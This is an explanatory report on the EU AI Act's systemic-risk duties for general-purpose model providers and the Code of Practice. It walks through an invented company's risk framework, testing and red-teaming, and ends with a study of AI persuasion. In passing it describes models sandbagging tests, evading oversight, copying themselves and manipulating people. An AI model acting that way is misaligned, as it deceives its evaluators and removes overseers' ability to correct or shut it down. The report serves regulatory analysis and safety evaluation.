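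Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, propose a trigger based on how many people interact directly with a model, through an app or other companies' products that connect to it. They have in mind risks such as bias, which can become serious when very many people use the same model, even a mediocre one. According to CADE's summary, *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, providers would report user numbers monthly, small providers would be exempt, and a model with millions of users could come under closer oversight.

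A test based on reach would cover a popular but unremarkable chatbot and miss a very capable model that only a few vetted companies can use. Reach also can't be measured until a model is released, which is too late for anyone who wants to test the model beforehand. Nor does it fit well with the Act's definition of systemic risk, which is based on capabilities.

### Proposals to change the threshold

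Whether the 10^25 threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If it is meant to pick out the leading models, it has to rise, because the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Catching every model above a fixed level of danger would instead require lowering it, because better algorithms let developers reach that level with less compute. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen does not become safer because a better model has come out. Erben and colleagues reply that society may adapt, for instance by using newer models for defence. That is plausible for software flaws, which defenders can patch, but less so for biological threats.

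One option is to raise the threshold. France and Germany have pushed for this to ease the burden on their own firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex (Bertuzzi, 2025). Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 FLOP because they think the Commission should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that the present threshold covers older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They also describe a moving threshold, set for example at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, already uses 10^26 and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

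The table applies these thresholds to the 25 models on Epoch AI's list that have a compute estimate. The threshold in the middle row is a tenth of Grok-3's compute.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Models at or above it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 25 | GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large 2 |
| 4.6 × 10^25 | 6 | GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| 10^26 | 2 | Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 |

Mistral is the only EU company on the list. Epoch estimates that its two models were trained with 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so either change would release both from the presumption. This helps to explain France's interest.

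Raising the threshold once would help only for a while. The compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, or tenfold in about a year and a half. If Epoch's median forecast is right, about 30 models will have passed 10^26 by the start of 2027, more than Erben and colleagues want the Commission to handle. They therefore recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year. But if the threshold changes often, a company might plan a training run while one threshold applies and finish it after another has replaced it.

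The EU could make it easier for providers to rebut a model's classification as posing systemic risk, which the Act now allows only in exceptional cases. Bertuzzi reported that experts including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio support revising the threshold together with a rebuttal mechanism. An easier procedure would help a company whose model was trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP but is now well behind the leaders. The Commission would have to assess more submissions, but providers would have to come forward with the evidence. If the threshold were high and providers had no duty to notify below it, the Commission would have to find capable models trained with less compute by itself. A low threshold with a workable rebuttal procedure therefore seems better for a regulator worried about missing a dangerous model.

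The Commission could add capability indicators. The Act already provides for this, and the JRC studies offer several designs. None is ready to use, since each leaves the cut-off or other important details for the regulator to decide.

The best argument for keeping the 10^25 threshold is that companies can plan around a fixed number. Including a harmless model also places little burden on a rich developer compared with the harm to everyone else if a dangerous model is left out. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker has objected that neither 10^25 nor the 10^26 in a 2023 US executive order has a clear scientific justification. That is true, but any replacement would also be partly arbitrary, including whatever number France, Germany or the JRC's experts might prefer.

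### The Commission's position

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. The Commission must therefore act when an amendment is necessary, but it has considerable discretion to decide when that is. Recent models have made a threshold from 2023 look outdated, so doing nothing is becoming harder to defend under this wording.

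In July 2025 the Commission planned to brief member states on an update at the AI Board's 18 September meeting. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission preferred to keep the update separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law, which it could do because a delegated act does not require reopening the AI Act.

An internal note from early February 2026 put a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, though it was unclear whether this ruled out adopting them in 2026. If the Commission follows that order, it could change the threshold well before it adopts any accompanying capability test.

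Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission still had not committed to an update, despite requests from experts and EU governments. He expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. The Commission's position since then is unclear. A company planning a large training run should check for a new delegated act before it relies on either number.

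## What providers must do: the legal duties and the Code of Practice

Article 55(1) gives the provider of a systemic-risk model four duties. It must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it
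- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure

The provider must also meet the duties that Article 53 places on most providers of general-purpose models. It must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

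Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets out the four extra duties in fewer than 150 words, without specifying how many tests are enough or how much risk is acceptable. The Code of Practice supplies the detail in its 40-page Safety and Security chapter, which turns the four duties into ten commitments, most of them divided into more specific "measures".

### How the Code came about and what it proves

Article 56 makes the AI Office responsible for getting codes of practice written. According to interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice*, 13 leading scientists drafted the Code in four iterations over eleven months, and more than 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments contributed. The chairs of the working groups on safety were the AI researchers Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The Act set a deadline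 of 2 May 2025, but the Commission published the Code on 10 July, ten weeks late and about three weeks before the duties began.

In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs say they assumed, when writing it, that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it. Epoch AI lists 12 developers, which is within that range.

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* reports that the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code adequately covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, acknowledges that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A company that signs the Code can still breach Article 55 if it tests its models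 poorly.

A harmonised standard, meaning a formal European technical standard, would give providers more protection than the Code of Practice. Under Article 55(2), a provider that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", so the Commission must assume that the provider complies with whatever the standard covers unless the Commission can show otherwise. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a paper on how the chapter applies to AI systems that act on their own, says that following the Code gives the same presumption. That is wrong, or at least no longer tenable, because Recital 41 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, says that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not give a presumption of conformity.

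In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that providers that neither sign the Code nor follow a standard carry out a gap analysis, comparing their measures with those in the Code. It also warns that these providers may receive more requests for information. Signatories can expect a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty, according to the Commission, as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. Non-signatories can therefore use other methods, but the Commission will probably still judge those methods against the Code.

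### What the 2026 amendment changed

Before July 2026, Article 56(6) let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union" through an implementing act, which is a binding decision on how to apply a law. The Act did not define "general validity". Approval would presumably have given the Code firmer legal standing across the EU, but the article would not have obliged any company to sign it.

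The Digital Omnibus removed this power. The amended paragraph requires the Commission to assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and to publish the result. Recital 41 explains that a code has too little legal effect to need an implementing act.

Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the Commission can no longer approve one. Read literally, this could mean that even signatories have to prove compliance by other means. Recital 41, however, indicates that providers should be able to rely on a code assessed as adequate. (It cites Article 54(2), apparently by mistake for 55(2).) A recital cannot override an article, but a court would probably use this one to resolve the confusion.

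The amendment left Article 56(9) unchanged, so the Commission can still set common rules by implementing act if it finds a code inadequate. Those rules would bind every provider, including those that refused to sign the code.

### Who has signed

At the start of August 2025, the Commission published a list of more than two dozen signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Most of the leading Western developers were on the list, but none of the large Chinese developers were.

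Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for model developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. The industry group CCIA similarly called the Code a "disproportionate burden" in a statement quoted in IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions on* (2025). Some of the Code's details do go beyond Article 55, such as the 20 working days it suggests for most evaluations. But the Act requires methods that reflect the state of the art, and someone has to specify those methods.

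Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and the copyright provisions were overreach. Because it did not sign the other chapters, it has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. For the duties in this section, xAI is in the same position as a full signatory.

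### An invented model: writing the Framework

Suppose that Dommel, a company in Eindhoven, has signed the Code and is planning a model called Merel. On 1 March 2027 it calculates that training will take 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the threshold, and it notifies the Commission on 15 March. It hopes to release Merel on 4 October. The example is invented, but its steps and deadlines come from the Code.

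Dommel first needs a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document that explains how it assesses systemic risks and decides whether they are acceptable. It must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, which means by 12 April, and no later than two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

The Framework has to describe:

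- the points during development at which Dommel will run extra, lighter tests
- its systemic risk tiers, or other criteria, and how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable
- the safeguards it would need once a model reaches each tier
- its forecasts of when a model will pass the highest tier that any of its models has reached so far
- whether and how governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed
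- who in the company is responsible for systemic risk
- how it will update the Framework

Dommel decides to run automated tests whenever Merel's training compute doubles and before it gives the model a new tool. For cyberattacks, it collects 40 realistic break-in tasks and sets three tiers. A model reaches tier 1 when it can complete 25% of the tasks, tier 2 at 50% and tier 3 at 80%. Dommel has to write this down in April, long before Merel is ready. The early deadline makes it harder to choose tiers that suit the results, although Dommel can revise the Framework later if it records how and why.

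Dommel's previous model reached tier 1, so the forecast concerns tier 2. The Code accepts a range of dates or a probability distribution, and lets a company use surveys or estimates it has produced with other providers. Dommel gives a 30% chance of passing tier 2 by the end of 2027 and 70% by the end of 2028, and explains its assumptions. The forecast could easily be wrong, but it gives the AI Office some warning and Dommel a reason to start building the tier 2 safeguards before it needs them.

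### From risks to an estimate

Before release, Dommel must carry out a full assessment, which starts with identifying the risks. The Code names four that every signatory must consider: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Dommel must also look for others among risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It considers the risk that people will follow bad medical advice from Merel, but decides that this is not a systemic risk under the Act. Much weaker models also give bad medical advice, so the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities.

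For each risk it has identified, Dommel then writes scenarios describing how the harm could come about. The Code lets the company decide how many to write and how detailed to make them. In one of Dommel's cyber scenarios, a small criminal gang uses Merel to find flaws in software that hospitals share, writes programs to exploit them and shuts down several hospitals at once.

The scenario affects how Dommel has to test Merel. Samwald and colleagues require testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. The tests must also match how customers will use the model, including any tools it will have. If the gang could connect Merel to hacking software and let it work overnight, it is not enough for a tester to type in one question and read the reply.

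Merel completes 11 of the 40 tasks in a first round with simple prompts. With better tools, more time and some further training, it completes 19, or 47.5%. Dommel has to use the second result. It also has to reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms because it recognises a test, and to include open-ended testing for unanticipated behaviour that the tasks don't cover. The evaluations must be accurate in the test setting, fairly indicate how the model behaves outside it, and be reproducible by other researchers.

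The testers need suitable qualifications, such as a PhD or three years' work in a relevant field. They also need enough staff and computing power and, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, 20 business days is an appropriate minimum for testing most risks with most methods. A company in a hurry to release a model can easily make it look safe by giving its testers too little time.

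Dommel next models the risk by tracing the steps from Merel's abilities to the closed hospitals, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It puts the chance of such an attack at 1–3% a year and the damage at €200–500 million, which gives an expected loss of €2–15 million a year. The Code doesn't require numbers, so Dommel could have written "unlikely" and "high impact", or given the risk a single score such as "moderate". Such terms are less falsely precise, but two companies may rate the same risk differently, one as "moderate" and the other as "critical", and the AI Office would struggle to compare their assessments.

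### Tiers, a safety margin and the decision

For each of the four named risks, a company must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It may add other factors to the tiers, such as risk estimates. For other systemic risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are not suitable.

Merel's score of 47.5% puts it just below tier 2. But the Code requires a safety margin to allow for errors in the tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. It does not set the size of the margin. Dommel has chosen 10 percentage points, so it treats the score as 57.5% and Merel as a tier 2 model.

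The margin is modest for a test of 40 tasks. The standard error, a measure of how far chance alone tends to move a score, is √(0.475 × 0.525 ÷ 40), or about 8 percentage points. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 32% to 63%, so Dommel can't tell from this result whether Merel's true success rate on tasks like these is above 50%. A more cautious company would use more tasks or a wider margin.

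Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, both one by one and taken together. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. Dommel's Framework allows the release of a tier 2 model only if safeguards keep its success rate below 25%, even when skilled testers try to get around them. (This rule is Dommel's own. The Code requires safeguards that are robust enough, but sets no percentage.)

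Dommel trains Merel to refuse requests for help with attacks and adds a filter that blocks suspicious ones. Testers get past both on 14 tasks, or 35%, which is too high even before adding the margin. Dommel then improves the filter and limits the model's more advanced security functions to customers it has vetted. Testers posing as ordinary users now succeed on 4 tasks, or 10%, which becomes 20% with the margin. Dommel decides that the cyber risk is acceptable. It has to repeat this process for the other risks and then judge the overall risk, although the Code gives no method for adding up, say, a cyber risk and a biological one.

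The commitment covers development and use as well as release. Read strictly, it might require Dommel to stop training Merel if the risks of continuing became unacceptable. It is uncertain whether the Commission could enforce this against a model that never reaches the market, because the Act has an exemption for research.

### Filing the Model Report

Dommel has to explain in detail, in a Safety and Security Model Report, why the risks are acceptable, what margins it used, and under what foreseeable conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. The report also describes the model, the decision to proceed, the safeguards and their limits, and how Dommel expects to develop the model over the next six months.

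The report must also include the results of every relevant evaluation, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. The AI Office can ask for more. Random selection prevents a company from picking the five samples that make its model look most harmless. The report must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from the model at its full capability.

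Dommel must give the AI Office the report by the day of release, with redactions only where national security law requires them. Dommel can file up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the reasons for proceeding and any developments that materially change the wider risk landscape.

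The Code does not require the AI Office to approve the report before Merel goes on sale. If Dommel files on the morning of 4 October, it can release the model that afternoon, even if the AI Office has not finished reading the report. The manufacturer of a new medicine, by contrast, has to wait for permission before selling it in the EU.

After release, Dommel must keep monitoring the model, for example through user feedback and reports of misuse. It must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe the report's justification no longer holds. If the cause is Dommel's own change to the model, such as giving Merel a powerful new tool, Dommel must finish a new assessment and update the report before customers get the change.

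Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model has not changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model qualifies for the lighter treatment described below. They must send each update to the AI Office within five business days of its approval.

| Step | Deadline in the Act or the Code | Date for Merel |
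|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Two weeks after learning that the model will pass the threshold | 15 March 2027 |
| Approve the Framework | Four weeks after notifying, and at least two weeks before release | 12 April 2027 |
| Give the AI Office the Framework | Five business days after approval | 19 April 2027 |
| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | 4 October, or 25 October 2027 |
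| Update the Model Report | At least every six months for the most capable models | 4 April 2028 |
| Review the Framework | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there are signs that it is inadequate | 4 October 2028 |

In its yearly review, Dommel must check whether the Framework is still good enough for its models, including those it expects to develop over the next 12 months, and whether it has followed the Framework. It must record any breaches and the reasons for them.

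Signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information. An outside researcher may therefore be unable to tell whether a company has kept to its own risk tiers.

### Outside evaluators

Besides running its own tests, Dommel must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. They need expertise in the risk and in testing models, and they must be able to keep information secure. They may not depend on Dommel financially, operationally or through management. The definition leaves some doubt about whether a testing firm that earns much of its income from one developer is independent, since ordinary fees could amount to financial dependence.

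A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable, and explain in the Model Report why no outside evaluator took part.

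The second exception is reasonable as long as few organisations can test for risks such as biological weapons. But it could reward a company for offering unattractive terms. If Dommel offered evaluators too little money or an unrealistic schedule, it might fail to appoint anyone and still release the model with a slightly larger safety margin. The AI Office would need to look at the terms of the call as well as its outcome.

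After release, Dommel must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It must let them see any chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering. The Code of Practice bars Dommel from retaliating against these evaluators, legally or technically, as long as they follow certain rules, such as not misusing user data. Dommel normally cannot delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days. These evaluations could catch problems that both earlier rounds missed, but by then people are already using the model.

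### The lighter path for similar models

If Dommel later releases Merel Mini, a smaller and weaker version of Merel, it can compare the new model with Merel instead of repeating the whole process. It does this separately for each risk, and must first show that Merel is a "safe reference model". Merel qualifies if it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result, the AI Office has its Model Report, and there is no other good reason to doubt that it is safe. Dommel must also know enough about Merel's design and behaviour, but the Code assumes that a company does for its own models.

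Merel Mini then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if three things are true:

- Dommel foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur
- Merel Mini scores no higher than Merel on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk
- no known difference between the two models, such as weaker safeguards, would materially raise the risk

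Dommel then does not need outside evaluators before or after release. If Merel Mini qualifies for every risk, Dommel can also skip the six-monthly updates and does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report. It must still identify the risks and file the report. If new evidence shows that Merel was not safe, Dommel has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the process it skipped.

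A model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can also serve as a reference, even if it never went through the full assessment. This gives providers limited leeway in 2027, because the new model cannot be more capable than a reference model that is two years old. The bigger weakness is that the comparison relies on quick benchmarks, which may miss a dangerous skill in one narrow area.

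### Responsibility inside the company

The Framework must also name the people accountable for managing systemic risk. Commitment 8 of the Code divides this work into four responsibilities, and the table shows how Dommel might allocate them.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who has it at Dommel |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages systemic risk | Risk committee of the supervisory board |
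| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Heads of research and product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the risk owners, and carrying out risk assessments | Chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the process is adequate | Head of internal audit, with outside auditors as needed |

The chief risk officer cannot also run research or product development. Otherwise, the person who wants to release Merel in October could be the one who checks whether it is ready. A small company can use a simpler arrangement, such as giving oversight to one board member instead of a committee.

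This resembles the "three lines of defence" that many banks use, in which managers own the risks of their business, a separate risk team monitors them, and internal auditors check both. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) had already suggested how AI companies could adopt this structure. In its version, research leads and product managers are in the first line, and senior executives are ultimately responsible for their work.

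The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines how to interpret Commitment 8 and identifies the allocation of these four responsibilities as the part that most needs clarification. It considers the text's wording, context and purpose, best practice in other safety-critical industries, and the EU law principles that duties should be proportionate and rules should have practical effect. It also gives companies a detailed checklist.

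The second principle should make it hard for a company to comply only on paper. Commitment 8 also requires the company to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. A chief risk officer who needs the head of research's permission to run a test has little authority. The company must also promote a "healthy risk culture", and the Code's examples include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns.

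### The objection that companies judge themselves

Dommel chose its own tiers, safety margin and rule for when a tier 2 model is safe enough, and then decided that Merel had passed. If it had set the tier 2 threshold at 70% instead of 50%, Merel's score of 57.5% would have been too low for tier 2. Dommel could then have released the model without the second round of safeguards, and perhaps without the first.

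The final version of the Code made this easier. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* found that the drafters had cut detail on what a Framework should contain and relied more on general principles. The Commission may have hoped that companies would converge on common requirements. They may well do so, but competitors who all want to release models could also settle on lax ones.

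The Code limits how much a company can decide for itself. The company must justify its tiers to the AI Office, use methods at or beyond the state of the art, and provide enough evidence for someone else to check its conclusions. It must also cover all four named risks.

Two signatories' published frameworks show why that last requirement matters for harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 dropped persuasion from the risks for which the company sets capability thresholds, and OpenAI said it would address persuasion through usage rules and other policies. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* added a threshold for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations. This does not show that OpenAI is in breach, because its document came out three months before the final Code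 and either company may have given the AI Office a fuller version. The Code now requires both companies to have a tier for manipulation, but it lets each decide how high to set it.

The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code reply indirectly in their statement. They say they faced difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, and they describe the Code as one part of a wider regime that depends on the Commission. They wanted regular reviews of the chapter, for example every two years, with further guidance from the AI Office in between. They also asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel, an AI safety unit of 100 people, and 200 people in total to implement the Act.

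This answer is good only if the AI Office has the staff to challenge what companies send it. Dommel knows its own tiers and perhaps what its competitors publish, but the AI Office receives every signatory's Framework in full. If Dommel set tier 2 at 70% and four of its competitors set theirs close to 50%, an official with the time and expertise to compare them could ask Dommel to explain the difference.

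## How the four named risks were chosen

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) is broad and names no specific risks. The Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess four: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Much of the material for this list comes from one of the Act's recitals.

### The examples in recital 110

Recital 110 of the Act contains two lists. One is broad and includes major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The other gives concerns that "international approaches" had identified by the time legislators wrote the Act. The table shows where these appear in the Code.

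| Concern in the recital | Place in the final Code |
|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Named risk |
| Offensive cyber capability | Named risk |
| Misuse, and loss of control over a model's aims | Control is a named risk; misuse is part of the other three |
| Models that copy themselves or train other models | Part of loss of control |
| Use of tools, such as control of physical systems | Possible source of risk |
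| Harmful bias and discrimination | Example to consider, and possible source of risk |
| Disinformation and harm to privacy | Examples to consider; disinformation overlaps with harmful manipulation |
| Chain reactions affecting a whole city or community | Feature that helps to show a risk is systemic |

The recital does not rank these concerns, and it mentions discrimination in the same sentence as chemical weapons. Requiring every signatory to assess the risk from chemical weapons but not discrimination was therefore a choice made in drafting the Code.

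### Types and sources of risk

Appendix 1 of the Safety and Security chapter, published by the European Commission, begins with the five types of harm in the Act's definition. It adds examples that signatories must draw on when they look for risks, including risks to public mental health, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security and democratic processes. The examples also include concentration of power and child sexual abuse material.

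The appendix then lists possible sources of risk, in three groups:

- capabilities, or what a model can do, such as planning far ahead, evading human oversight or automating AI research
- propensities, or what it tends to do, such as showing discriminatory bias, making things up or colluding with other models
- affordances and context, or the conditions in which people use it, such as its tools, its number of users and how easily someone can remove its safeguards

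A model may be able to write convincing lies but rarely write them unprompted. If a campaign group can instruct it to lie and connect it to a million phone numbers, the conditions of use matter more than the model's tendencies. A listed capability is therefore not proof of a systemic risk, and many of these capabilities are also useful.

The first three named risks are, in brief, that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down, and that it enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. The fourth, harmful manipulation, is the distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour. A signatory that thinks its model doesn't pose one of these risks must still assess that risk and find it acceptable, because the drafters had already decided that all four qualify as systemic risks.

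### When a provider must add another risk

For risks other than the four named ones, Measure 2.1 requires a signatory to list risks that could stem from its model, analyse their nature and sources, and decide which are systemic. The signatory must consider incidents, research, what it knows about similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office and the scientific panel.

To count as systemic, a risk has to meet all three parts of the definition in Article 3(65), which cover advanced capabilities, impact on the EU market and spread at scale. The Code calls these the essential characteristics. Six other characteristics strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic: it grows with the model's capability, grows with its reach, develops quickly, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people cause disproportionate harm.

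Dommel, the invented company planning a model called Merel, might consider two risks to fundamental rights. One is that recruiters will use Merel to sort CVs and Merel will favour men. This could harm many people, but if much weaker models show the same bias, Dommel can leave the risk off its list, as it did with bad medical advice.

The other is that Merel can identify who wrote anonymous posts by comparing writing style and personal details across thousands of websites. Suppose earlier models mostly failed at this and Merel usually succeeds. The risk is then specific to advanced capabilities, affects privacy and free expression across the EU, and can spread through every product built on Merel. One person could also unmask thousands of others, who could not become anonymous again. Dommel would have to add this risk, write scenarios for it, test for it and decide what level is acceptable.

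Most cases will be less clear. For instance, bias might become harder to detect as models improve, and a company could reasonably disagree with the AI Office about whether that makes bias a new risk. Under the Code's recitals, signatories are to interpret Appendix 1 in good faith and take the precautionary principle into account, so a lack of data is a weak reason to drop a risk.

### What changed between the drafts

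The first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appeared on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). Critics objected to the list of risks from the start. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, wrote that the first draft neglected proven harms to fundamental rights "in favor of theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" (CDT, 2024).

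The Commission released the third draft on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). This draft made the division much sharper. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs listed the present four as "selected" risks and put discrimination, privacy, the environment and democratic processes in a separate appendix of risks "for potential consideration". A signatory had to go beyond the four only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose another systemic risk.

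The chairs gave two reasons for the change. They wanted the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, as the Act's definition requires. They also thought some of the omitted risks were serious but that other rules dealt with them better. They pointed to the Act's own rules for AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act, which regulate online platforms and dominant digital companies. They did not specify which rules covered which risk.

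The final Code of July 2025 kept the four risks but made the search for others more demanding. Signatories must now carry out that search for every model that goes through the full assessment, and they now "will draw upon" the examples when they do. The Code also added the capability to cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the possible sources of risk. But it turned the Act's three criteria into essential characteristics, which gives a company a clear reason to exclude older and more familiar harms.

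### The dispute over fundamental rights

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the selected risks left out discrimination and privacy, although recital 110 mentions both and the Act's definition expressly covers fundamental rights. In CDT's *Joint Letter CSO CoP* (2025), a group of civil-society organisations added that the draft included fundamental rights only "on an informational basis". They thought this made the Code a poor model for future standards and departed from the international scientific report on AI safety, which recognises such risks.

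Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, also objected to the choice of risks in its comments, *EU AI Act*. It wanted companies to focus on more immediate concerns instead of predicting the state of the technology years ahead.

The chairs' argument about advanced capabilities is legally strong. A recital can help interpret Article 3(65), but it cannot remove the requirement that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, and biased software existed long before large language models. The description of the selected risks as theoretical also now looks wrong, at least for cyber offence, given what Claude Mythos can do.

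The argument about other laws is weaker. If a model favours men, every recruitment tool built on it may inherit the bias, and small firms may be unable to correct it, as Mozilla warned during the negotiations. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared general-purpose models to car engines, which regulators hold to safety standards instead of certifying each vehicle that uses them. She was defending the Code in general, but her comparison also supports correcting bias in the model itself.

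The 2026 amendments widened this gap. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring will not apply until December 2027, so until then one of the laws the chairs relied on won't protect job applicants. The GDPR and anti-discrimination law still apply, but neither requires a model's maker to test it for bias before release in the way the Code requires tests for cyberattacks.

### What harmful manipulation means

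The Code defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model enables "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", whether of the public or of a few people who make important decisions. The means can be persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The Code emphasises long conversations and influence that people do not know about or cannot reasonably detect.

The third draft's definition of manipulation was narrower in one respect. It required that the manipulation make people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that caused or was likely to cause significant harm on a large scale. The final version also covers manipulation of beliefs, so a campaign that convinces millions of people of something false could count even if nobody can show that it changed anyone's vote.

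The third draft was stricter in another respect. As a guide, it treated the risk as present unless a provider could rule out, without reasonable doubt, that a system built on its model could use the manipulative techniques described in the Commission's guidelines on banned practices. Hardly any provider could have ruled this out for a capable chatbot, and the drafters removed this test.

The remaining difficulty is distinguishing distortion from ordinary persuasion. A chatbot that uses accurate evidence to convince someone to stop smoking has changed a belief without distorting it. A provider can measure fairly easily how much a model changes people's opinions, but to identify distortion it must also check whether the model's claims were true and whether the model concealed its purpose.

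### Testing AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experimental study of this kind so far. Researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and two other universities analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI model or a human persuader, without telling them which, and asked them to rate the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information.

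The human side was unusually strong. The selected laypeople had qualified through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. Most of the groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on opinion, compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
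|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

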